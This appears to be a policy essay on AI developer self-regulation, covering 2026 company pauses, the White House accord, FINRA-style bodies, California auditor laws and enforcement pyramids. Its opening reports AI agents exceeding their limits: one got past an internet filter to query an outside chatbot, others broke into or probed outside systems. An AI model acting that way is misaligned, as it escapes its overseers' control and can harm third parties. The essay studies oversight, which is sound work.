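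In September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

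These decisions are evidence for self-regulation. Nobody has reported that a regulator ordered them, and delaying a flagship product is expensive for a company trying to raise tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example because the company acted on a test result before the public had the model.

Most of the other pauses came after models had already escaped their limits. The Philadelphia Electric Company likewise made serious reforms at Peach Bottom only after the scandal. The August pause also failed to prevent September's incident, though a chatbot query is much less serious than a break-in.

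OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to act, because a model that ignores its instructions is a faulty product. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a model that always obeys its customers, even one who wants to build a weapon.

No company had to pause for long while its rivals kept going. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses came within weeks of each other, and Meta said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it. A developer that expects its rivals to slow down gives up less by pausing. A long pause by one company alone, which Anthropic's new policy excludes, remains untested.

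Critics of OpenAI think it stopped too late. The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. But if the account of the emails is accurate, the company should have slowed down and did not. Outsiders rarely learn of such cases, while companies have good reason to announce their pauses, so the public record probably makes developers look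 more cautious than they are.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which is about a page long. The accord first makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four "layers of controls and audits".

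The original accord contained no deadlines. The White House's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed some with them. The task force had adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The table lists the four layers with the dates that CNA (2026) quotes from the White House's statement.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date | What the accord leaves open |
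|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How effective the controls must be |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
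| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who is qualified, what counts as independent, and what to test |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive the teams' and auditors' reports, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee does nothing |

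The clause on hacking is the only one that requires a particular result from the models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to the break-ins that three of the signatories had disclosed. If the clause is taken literally, a company would breach it the next time one of its agents broke into somebody's computer. The other clauses mostly concern the company's procedures, so a company could satisfy them and still have a dangerous model if its controls worked as designed but were poorly designed.

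Besides the four layers, the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and that the companies would do more.

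The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It makes fewer promises, all of them about safety controls, and calls for an outside check. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* compares that check to the independent testing that banks, manufacturers and public companies already use, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

### Dates without a standard

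The deadlines make the accord easier to check, but they come in an awkward order. Each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards the auditor will apply. The board committee's first review is due on the same day as those standards, so the committee can confirm that the team, the auditor and the standards exist, but it will have had little time to find out whether they work. The companies also only "will aim" to hold the review by then. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by 31 December, a requirement that does not appear in CNA's account of the statement.

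Companies face no penalty for missing a date. Mondaq notes that the accord names no agency to supervise them and sets up no government certification. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission may still be able to act against a company for breaking its public promise, as the Cato Institute suggested, but Duball observes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

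The accord sets no common standard either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them. Her objection is still sound, and the history of the 737 MAX supports it.

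The companies' regular meetings could eventually produce a standard. The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious place to hold them, but its membership doesn't match the accord's. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, and xAI signed it but is not a Forum member. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their separate standards body. The Forum now mainly passes on information and advice, and it would need new powers and more members to hold the signatories to a common rule.

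The other large omission is a duty to publish. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the company to show the report to the government, customers or the public, or to report an incident to anybody outside. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish what they had done to meet such commitments, for example in a report after six months. Unless companies do so, anyone who tries to score the accord in 2028 will have the same trouble that Wang and colleagues had with the 2023 commitments.

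A separate voluntary scheme has a similar weakness. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for government reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by August. On the day they were to brief the invited companies, the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Other developers might have had to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

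OpenAI has said it will disclose more than the accord requires. In November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators and said their work would support its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible.

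This is far more than Wang and colleagues could see, and OpenAI says that public reports will follow. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and the questions, and it can end the arrangement, so the best sign of independence would be a published report that OpenAI did not like. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, helping them correct faults in the models. That is useful, but if Goodfire later had to judge the result, it could face the conflict of interest that Desai describes.

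The companies may soon have a stronger reason to keep their commitments. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. A similar threat of government action made the advertising industry's own regulators tougher. If all six companies meet the January deadline, it will be hard to separate the accord's effect from that of the new Congress.

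## Private oversight backed by public authority

Under the White House accord, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor and can replace one whose findings it dislikes. Several proposals would still have private experts check developers, but would use state power to make developers listen to them. The proposals differ in who pays the experts, who can dismiss them, and what a developer loses by breaking the rules.

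### Compulsory membership

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and some White House officials have looked to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers and the successor to the National Association of Securities Dealers. In the Lawfare article *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) explains how FINRA works and how Congress could copy it.

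A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms, to trade securities in the United States. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes rules on matters such as how firms treat customers, supervise staff and keep records, and the SEC can reject or change them. A major revision goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine or suspend them, make them repay customers, or permanently bar them from the business. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

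Thomas wants Congress to create a new agency that would do for AI what the SEC does for securities. Every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join a self-regulatory organisation, which would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. For example, if a model scored above a set limit on the organisation's test for help with biological weapons, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before releasing it. If the developer released the model without doing so, the organisation could suspend the model, fine the developer or, in an extreme case, bar the developer from operating. If the organisation did nothing, the agency could sue.

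This would fix the main weakness of the five developers' pact in the worked example. A developer could not leave a compulsory body, and having its best model suspended would probably cost it far more than the $10 million it could gain by cheating.

The industry's own plan is much weaker. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models for tests of dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first, but passing through the tests would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without the government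 after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Their body would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors, but the reports don't explain how it would enforce any of this. FINRA can end a broker's career because federal law makes membership compulsory, whereas a developer expelled from this body could carry on as before.

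### Licensed private regulators

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different design called regulatory markets. The government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them, and each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators. In the version Thomas describes, a public expert group sets and updates the standards, and a developer can't release a model until a licensed auditor approves it. The developer pays the auditor and can switch to another, but only the government can revoke an auditor's licence.

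Because the private regulators compete for business, they have a reason to find cheaper and better ways to test models. Thomas doubts that this arrangement would save the government much work. To check an auditor's approvals, the expert group would have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the auditor's work. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless auditor could approve dangerous models for years before anything went wrong. Thomas suggests that auditors could instead check whether developers follow required procedures, which is easier to verify. But Responsible Care also required chemical companies to follow practices rather than achieve results, and it did little to reduce their emissions.

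### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that take more care than the law would otherwise demand. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for damages when a customer misused its model. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so developers would presumably pay them and choose between them. A developer that lost its certificate would lose its legal protection but could still sell its models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that trying several approaches at once is better.

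The reward is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents would cost. A developer that expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $5 million a year won't join a body whose rules cost it $30 million. A start-up that couldn't pay a court judgment anyway has even less reason to join. The scheme would therefore appeal mainly to rich developers that expect courts to hold them responsible for their customers' crimes.

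It would also remove much of developers' incentive to prevent misuse. The public might still gain from the exchange if the certifying body did its job well, since precautions are worth more than a lawsuit after a catastrophe. But if the body did its job badly, developers would have less reason to be careful than they have now, and victims could be left with nobody to sue except a criminal with no money to pay damages.

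### What California enacted

California considered a similar exchange but enacted a much milder law. As of April 2025, its bill SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. Legislators had removed the immunity and a planned state commission on AI standards by the time the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

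The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors whose expertise the state recognises. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. A developer may pay such an auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

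Developers don't have to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit might help the developer's defence, but that is a far smaller benefit than immunity. Auditors must report to the state each year on their methods and any changes in their funding, but they don't have to report what they found.

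The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. It covers anyone who checks whether an AI system's internal controls comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit without joining a state register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registering mostly means filing information, such as the auditor's certifications and standard procedure, and involves no test of skill.

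The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor can't judge controls it helped to design. Desai saw this kind of self-review as one of the dangers of the White House accord. The auditor also can't assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the controls being audited at the developer within the past 12 months. Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final text lets them start looking as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants follow their profession's standards instead of these rules.

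An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, though it first gets a chance to fix the problem. The auditor's report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Both California laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to use them. Illinois's law does require some developers to undergo audits, as would the proposed federal FRONTIER Act.

| Design | Who pays the checker | Who can dismiss it | What a breach costs the developer |
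|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory organisation, as Thomas proposes | All members, through fees | No developer, though the agency can overrule it | A fine, suspension of the model or a ban |
| Regulatory market | The developer | The developer can switch; the government can revoke the licence | It can't release the model |
| Ball's scheme | Presumably the developer | The developer can switch or leave; the government oversees the bodies | It loses its protection from lawsuits over misuse |
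| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | The developer can switch or do without; the state can remove the auditor | No penalty under these laws |

### A developer that shops for a lenient auditor

Suppose a developer has an unsafe model and can choose from five auditors, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can try them in turn and keep failed audits secret, the chance that at least one passes the model is 67 per cent. If an agency chooses the auditor, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

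All five auditors in the example are honest. In a real market, auditors that passed more models would probably win more clients, so even honest ones would feel pressure to be lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. That arrangement damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

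California's ban on payment by results solves only part of the problem, because an auditor on a fixed fee could still lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. The risk is greater in regulatory markets, where developers must get an auditor's approval but can choose the auditor. These markets therefore depend on the government noticing which auditors are too lenient.

Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Thomas describes one in a model of this kind. If one member has a serious enough safety lapse, the government can withdraw its approval of the whole private body, and every member loses its legal protection. Careful developers would then have a strong reason to avoid a lenient body. But the model also allows specialised bodies with only a few members, where each developer has few others watching it. Thomas proposes requiring a minimum number of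 members.

A body like FINRA largely avoids the problem because brokers have no other body to join. In a similar body for AI developers, the problem would return if each developer could hire its own auditor, so the body would have to do the audits itself or assign the auditors.

An agency could also assign auditors under the other designs and pay them from a common fund, so that developers could neither choose nor dismiss their auditors. But the agency would have to know which auditors were competent, and few people can test frontier models well. Auditors would also have less reason to improve their methods if they got work regardless, and that incentive is much of the point of a regulatory market. A milder remedy would let a developer choose an auditor from an approved list for a fixed term, and require the developer to disclose every audit it starts. In the example, everyone could then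 see that several auditors had failed the model before one passed it.

### A body dominated by its two largest members

Thomas expects a self-regulatory organisation for AI to have perhaps a dozen members. If two of them earn most of the industry's revenue, and fees rise with revenue, those two will supply most of the budget. They can also lend the most experts to the committees that draft the rules. They could use this influence to keep the rules weak, or to make them hard for rivals to meet.

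On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory audits and risk assessments. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls them "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has objected to a small group of AI companies setting the rules for everyone.

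Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to build, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. This is a good answer for firms that can afford to train such models, but a rule can exclude a rival without being expensive. Ball notes that open-weight developers often can't monitor how people use their models. Two closed developers could therefore vote to make monitoring compulsory. The rule would cost them little because they already monitor use, but it would shut out an open-weight competitor. It might also be right on safety grounds, so outsiders would struggle to tell why the two had voted for it.

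One remedy is to put outsiders on the board. After economists found in 1994 that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profits high, the SEC required more public representatives in the governance of securities markets. Most of FINRA's directors must now be independent of the industry. Thomas would give every AI developer a seat, so a body with 12 members would need at least 13 independent directors to match FINRA. Even then, the Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public directors develop conflicts of interest and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. This is a particular risk in AI because many of the people who know enough to serve have probably worked for a leading developer or might want to.

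The agency's power to overrule the body is a stronger check, since the two largest members can't outvote a government. But the agency's staff have to understand what they are reviewing. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced AI or judging the labs' precautions, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). If he is right, the agency would have to rely on the industry for information, as the FAA relied on Boeing. The Council on Foreign Relations' experts would go further and bar AI companies from funding the work of defining what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment instead. This would weaken the largest members' influence over the rules, though the people writing them might know less about the latest models.

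In Ball's scheme, a small developer that disliked one body's rules could join another, but the two largest developers could also leave a strict body for a lenient one. Competition between private overseers protects small developers from regulatory capture but makes it easier to seek out lenient oversight. A single compulsory body has the opposite effects. For catastrophic hazards, the single body looks better if an agency can overrule it, because one lenient approval could do more harm than a large loss of competition. Competing certifiers are easier to defend for ordinary product faults, since customers will notice many of the mistakes.

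### When rivals agree on safety

Joint safety rules are agreements between competitors, which antitrust law restricts. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information from agreeing on the pace of development. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and sharing reports of jailbreaks or AI incidents is similar. An agreement to delay new models is more like an agreement between manufacturers to produce less.

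AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious and said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any lab that has a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

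Guidance would offer only limited protection, because states and private parties could still sue. One lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI down (The Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). The government can also reverse its position. In July 2026 the Justice Department revived a programme in which it tells companies by letter, in advance, whether it intends to challenge their plans. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026).

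A statute would reduce the antitrust risk. Thomas notes that FINRA can coordinate the conduct of rival brokers without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would lack that protection. Its standards for tests and incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge, but a rule requiring members to hold back a finished model would be much riskier, and that may be the most important rule when developers are racing. Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block training runs and releases, and has written that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

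## How regulators combine advice, encouragement and coercion for large and small firms

Even if a law binds every developer, officials still have to decide what to do when one breaks it. They can explain the rule and offer help, impose a fine, or try to shut the firm down. Responsive regulation is the theory that they should usually start with persuasion, get tougher if the firm resists, and relent when it complies. The best-known account is Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which combines game theory with studies of regulators around the world. Braithwaite had proposed enforced self-regulation ten years earlier.

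### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, starts from the idea that companies have mixed motives. Most obey the law most of the time because it is the law, some obey only when it pays, and the same manager may be public-spirited one day and greedy the next. Greedy managers will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that mostly punishes wastes money on litigation (a very punitive mine inspectorate, he writes, will spend "more time in court than in mines") and loses the goodwill of managers who are not greedy.

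His solution is an enforcement pyramid, a graded set of responses. In his example, a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent revocation. The pyramid narrows towards the top because most cases should end near the bottom. The steps would need to differ in other industries.

Suppose a paint factory leaks solvent fumes. An inspector explains the danger, and the manager agrees to repair the vents within a month. If he does, the agency takes no further action. If he doesn't, the agency sends a warning letter with a new deadline, and if he ignores that too, it fines the company. If the company treats the fine as a business expense, the agency prosecutes it and warns the owners that they could lose their licence next. Once they repair the vents, the agency checks the work, leaves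 the licence alone and returns to ordinary visits. If the inspector finds a loose cover two years later, she starts with a conversation again.

Easing enforcement when a firm reforms matters as much as escalating it, because a firm that expects to stay on a blacklist whatever it does has no reason to reform. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) adds that officials should explain their disapproval fully, treat the firm with respect and listen to its objections, but not back away from sanctions if it makes no genuine effort.

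John Braithwaite describes a second pyramid, for whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses this freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, then to direct rules with punishment at officials' discretion, and finally to direct rules with automatic punishment. A trade association that wants to keep self-regulation has a reason to pressure its worst members.

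### Why cooperation can pay

The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar conclusion without assuming that firms have a conscience. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) bases its main example on two pollution cases in California. In one, a company and an agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost less. In the other, the company and the agency fought long legal battles before the company installed the smallest scrubber it could. The table gives Scholz's estimates for these two outcomes and his hypothetical figures for the other two.

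| | The agency is flexible | The agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| The firm complies in good faith | Firm pays $2 million; emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| The firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

If they deal with each other only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict (bottom right), although both would prefer that the firm comply and the agency be lenient (top left). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

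The result can change if they meet every year. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, which means that it starts by being flexible and then treats the firm each year according to how the firm behaved the year before. The firm must now weigh this year's saving against next year's trouble. Scholz uses a discount factor, *w*, for how much the firm cares today about a dollar it will pay next year, allowing for the chance that there is no next year. He takes 0.8 as typical of an industrial company. The total cost to the firm, in today's money, is then:

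always complying: 2 + 2(0.8) + 2(0.8)² + … = $10 million

always evading: 1 + 3(0.8) + 3(0.8)² + … = $13 million

Evading every other year costs about $11.7 million, so honesty is cheapest. In general, the firm does best by cooperating, even if it has cheated before, when

*w* > the larger of (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*)

Here the firm's payoffs, in millions of dollars, are *t* = −1 for cheating a flexible agency, *r* = −2 when both cooperate, *p* = −3 when both fight, and *s* = −4 for complying with an agency that is strict anyway. Both fractions equal 0.5. Only a firm that cares very little about the future, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy, would keep cheating.

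All this assumes that the firm believes the agency will respond. If it expects strict enforcement in only half the years after it starts to cheat, always evading costs it $9 million, which is less than complying would cost. With these figures, the chance of strict enforcement in any given year has to be above about 63 per cent for complying to cost the firm less.

Braithwaite wants several steps instead of one drastic penalty. If a broadcasting regulator's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it can't use that power for an ordinary breach because the public and politicians wouldn't accept it, and the station knows this. A regulator that can send a letter, then impose a modest fine, then a larger one, can carry out each threat, and a firm at the first step can see that resisting will lead to heavier penalties.

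The top step still needs to be severe. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law, and called one group "Benign Big Guns" because they had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. One was the country's central bank, which could take over other banks but preferred to persuade them privately. Braithwaite suggests that such powers may be what makes private persuasion effective. He admits that the data couldn't show whether these agencies achieved their aims. An agency might also leave its powers unused because it is timid or too friendly with the industry.

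Scholz found that the gap between the penalties for cooperative and uncooperative firms matters more than the overall level of penalties. In a second example, based on workplace safety, cooperation was worthwhile only for firms with a discount factor above 0.67. Adding fines that were lower for cooperative firms reduced this threshold to 0.24, so many more firms would cooperate. Raising every firm's fine by the same amount would have made no difference. Letting cooperative firms use methods that were 10 per cent cheaper worked about as well as the graded fines. But when the agency demanded slightly more of cooperative firms, the threshold rose to 0.92, and few firms would have cooperated.

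Most firms may cooperate partly because they see others punished. Scholz quotes Chester Bowles, who worked at America's wartime price-control agency and estimated that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would always break it, and the other 75 per cent would probably comply if the threat to punish the 5 per cent was convincing. These figures were an administrator's impressions, and the proportions will differ between industries.

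Some statistical evidence also supports the theory. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees workplace safety in the United States, and many states run their own versions of its programme. Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, compared states and found that enforcement reduced injuries more where it was cooperative. He also found that the groups the policy was meant to help opposed cooperation and even sabotaged it. Their opposition is understandable, because outsiders can find it hard to tell a sensible inspector from a lax one.

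### Firms that resent punishment

Punishment may fail if a firm thinks it is unfair. Parker (2006), in *The "Compliance" Trap*, studied how Australia's competition regulator enforced the law against cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Fines alone often don't persuade managers that they did anything wrong, so the regulator could also tell them that they had cheated the public. But many Australians didn't see cartels as serious wrongdoing at the time, so businesses were likely to take this moral message as an insult. Insulted managers may comply less in the long run, and a big business can also lobby politicians to weaken the regulator. Parker expects most regulators to avoid this conflict by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively.

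Fairness can reduce the resentment. In survey research on the same regulator, Parker found that businesses managed compliance better, and had better attitudes to it, when they saw the regulator as both strong and fair. Fear of punishment also had some effect on their behavior. These results support responsive regulation, but only a minority of businesses saw the regulator as responsive. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes, as a hypothesis rather than a finding, that tit for tat is likely to succeed only if the regulator can bring the law and people's sense of right and wrong closer together.

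AI regulators could also struggle to enforce a law that lacks political support, and explaining a fine politely doesn't create that support. Frontier developers are rich enough to lobby hard, so a regulator that tells them they have behaved recklessly will need politicians who agree.

### Regulators who can't see, or act too late

Tit for tat also requires the regulator to know who cheated. Scholz models uncertainty by making each round of the game last as long as the regulator takes to find out what the firm did. If that takes two years instead of one, the discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.64. At four years it is about 0.41, and the polluter in the first example does better by cheating. Long delays are common. Scholz cites figures from around 1980 showing that OSHA had one inspector for every 1,515 workplaces, while California's dairy regulator had one for every 63 and a better reputation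 for cooperation.

Frontier AI has few developers, so a regulator could visit each one often, but understanding what it sees is harder. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and they call building up regulators' capacity an urgent priority. They also think it's easier for a regulator to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to write detailed rules for them. A developer's own incident reports would help, but only if they include incidents that make the developer look bad.

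Another objection is that starting with persuasion takes time. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky pointed out in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that a nuclear plant may explode before the regulator works out how far up the pyramid to go. At Peach Bottom, for example, INPO spent more than two years on private warnings before the NRC closed the plant. Nobody was hurt, largely because of luck.

In the earlier worked example, a $30 million precaution prevented an average of $50 million of harm a year. Each year the regulator spends on letters and meetings before the precaution is taken therefore allows roughly $50 million of harm on average, more than the precaution would have cost. The same delay does far less harm when the problem is a leaking vent at a paint factory.

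Supporters of the enforcement pyramid can reply that a regulator should respond to missing precautions before an accident happens. It can also start with stronger measures, by requiring a licence before a firm begins dangerous work or by suspending that work while it investigates. These are good answers where engineers know which precautions matter. But at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, neither INPO nor the NRC noticed the corrosion for years, so neither had a reason to escalate.

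Braithwaite argues that regulators should rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for written rules to keep up, as AI does. But the worst AI accidents could be irreversible, which is a reason to coerce early. A regulator might reasonably use persuasion for a late report or a badly written safety framework, but issue an order immediately when a developer is about to release a model without testing whether it can help build a weapon.

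### Why small firms need instructions

The pyramid treats a breach as a choice. In a small firm, the manager may simply not know the rule.

Large companies usually have safety staff, lawyers and a reputation to protect. Gunningham (1998) writes in *Environmental Management Systems and Community Participation* that big chemical companies are extremely vulnerable to bad publicity, so regulators and campaigners can put pressure on them without going to court. The industry's many small firms are harder to regulate. Most are unsophisticated and some barely make a profit. In Europe, about 98 per cent of the industry's 33,000 firms had fewer than 500 employees. A regulator can tell a large company to find its own hazards and prove that it controls them, but a small company may have nobody who could do this.

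Large firms' safety systems can also fail, as they did at BP and Boeing. Gunningham and Darren Sinclair studied Australian mining companies and found that a system designed at head office could be followed only on paper at a mine where managers and workers distrusted head office. Inspectors therefore need to visit a large firm's sites as well as read its manuals.

*Making an impact on SME compliance behaviour*, a study for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, examined small hair salons in six English council areas, where the councils inspected and advised them in different ways. It checked whether the salons followed the rules on hazardous substances, electrical safety and risk assessment. Owners who think of their work as cutting hair can easily overlook these rules, even though their salons use bleach and electrical equipment all day.

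In research published in 2005, Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp found that small firms tended to think they complied if they had done whatever the inspector told them at the last visit. Self-regulation requires firms to keep looking for new hazards themselves, but these firms didn't, and they often preferred to be told exactly what to do. In a separate study of food businesses, Yapp and Fairman found that owners lacked time, money and motivation, and didn't trust food safety law or the officers who enforced it, problems that a leaflet alone is unlikely to solve.

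Small firms also disagree about what a regulator is for. According to HSE (2016), those its inspectors targeted tended to see it as a rather threatening police force, while those that only used its website saw it as a remote but harmless source of information. Some wanted something in between, with the regulator working alongside them. That approach matches roughly the lower half of the pyramid, but a firm afraid of inspectors won't ask them for help.

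There is better evidence on what works for large firms. Brightmine's *Pick 'n' mix* reports that a review for HSE found general agreement that inspection, enforcement and advice were effective in large organisations and traditional industries. Specific instructions also have drawbacks, because somebody has to keep them up to date and a firm that follows a checklist may ignore a danger that isn't on it. These drawbacks matter more for AI developers than for hairdressers, because the dangers of AI are still changing.

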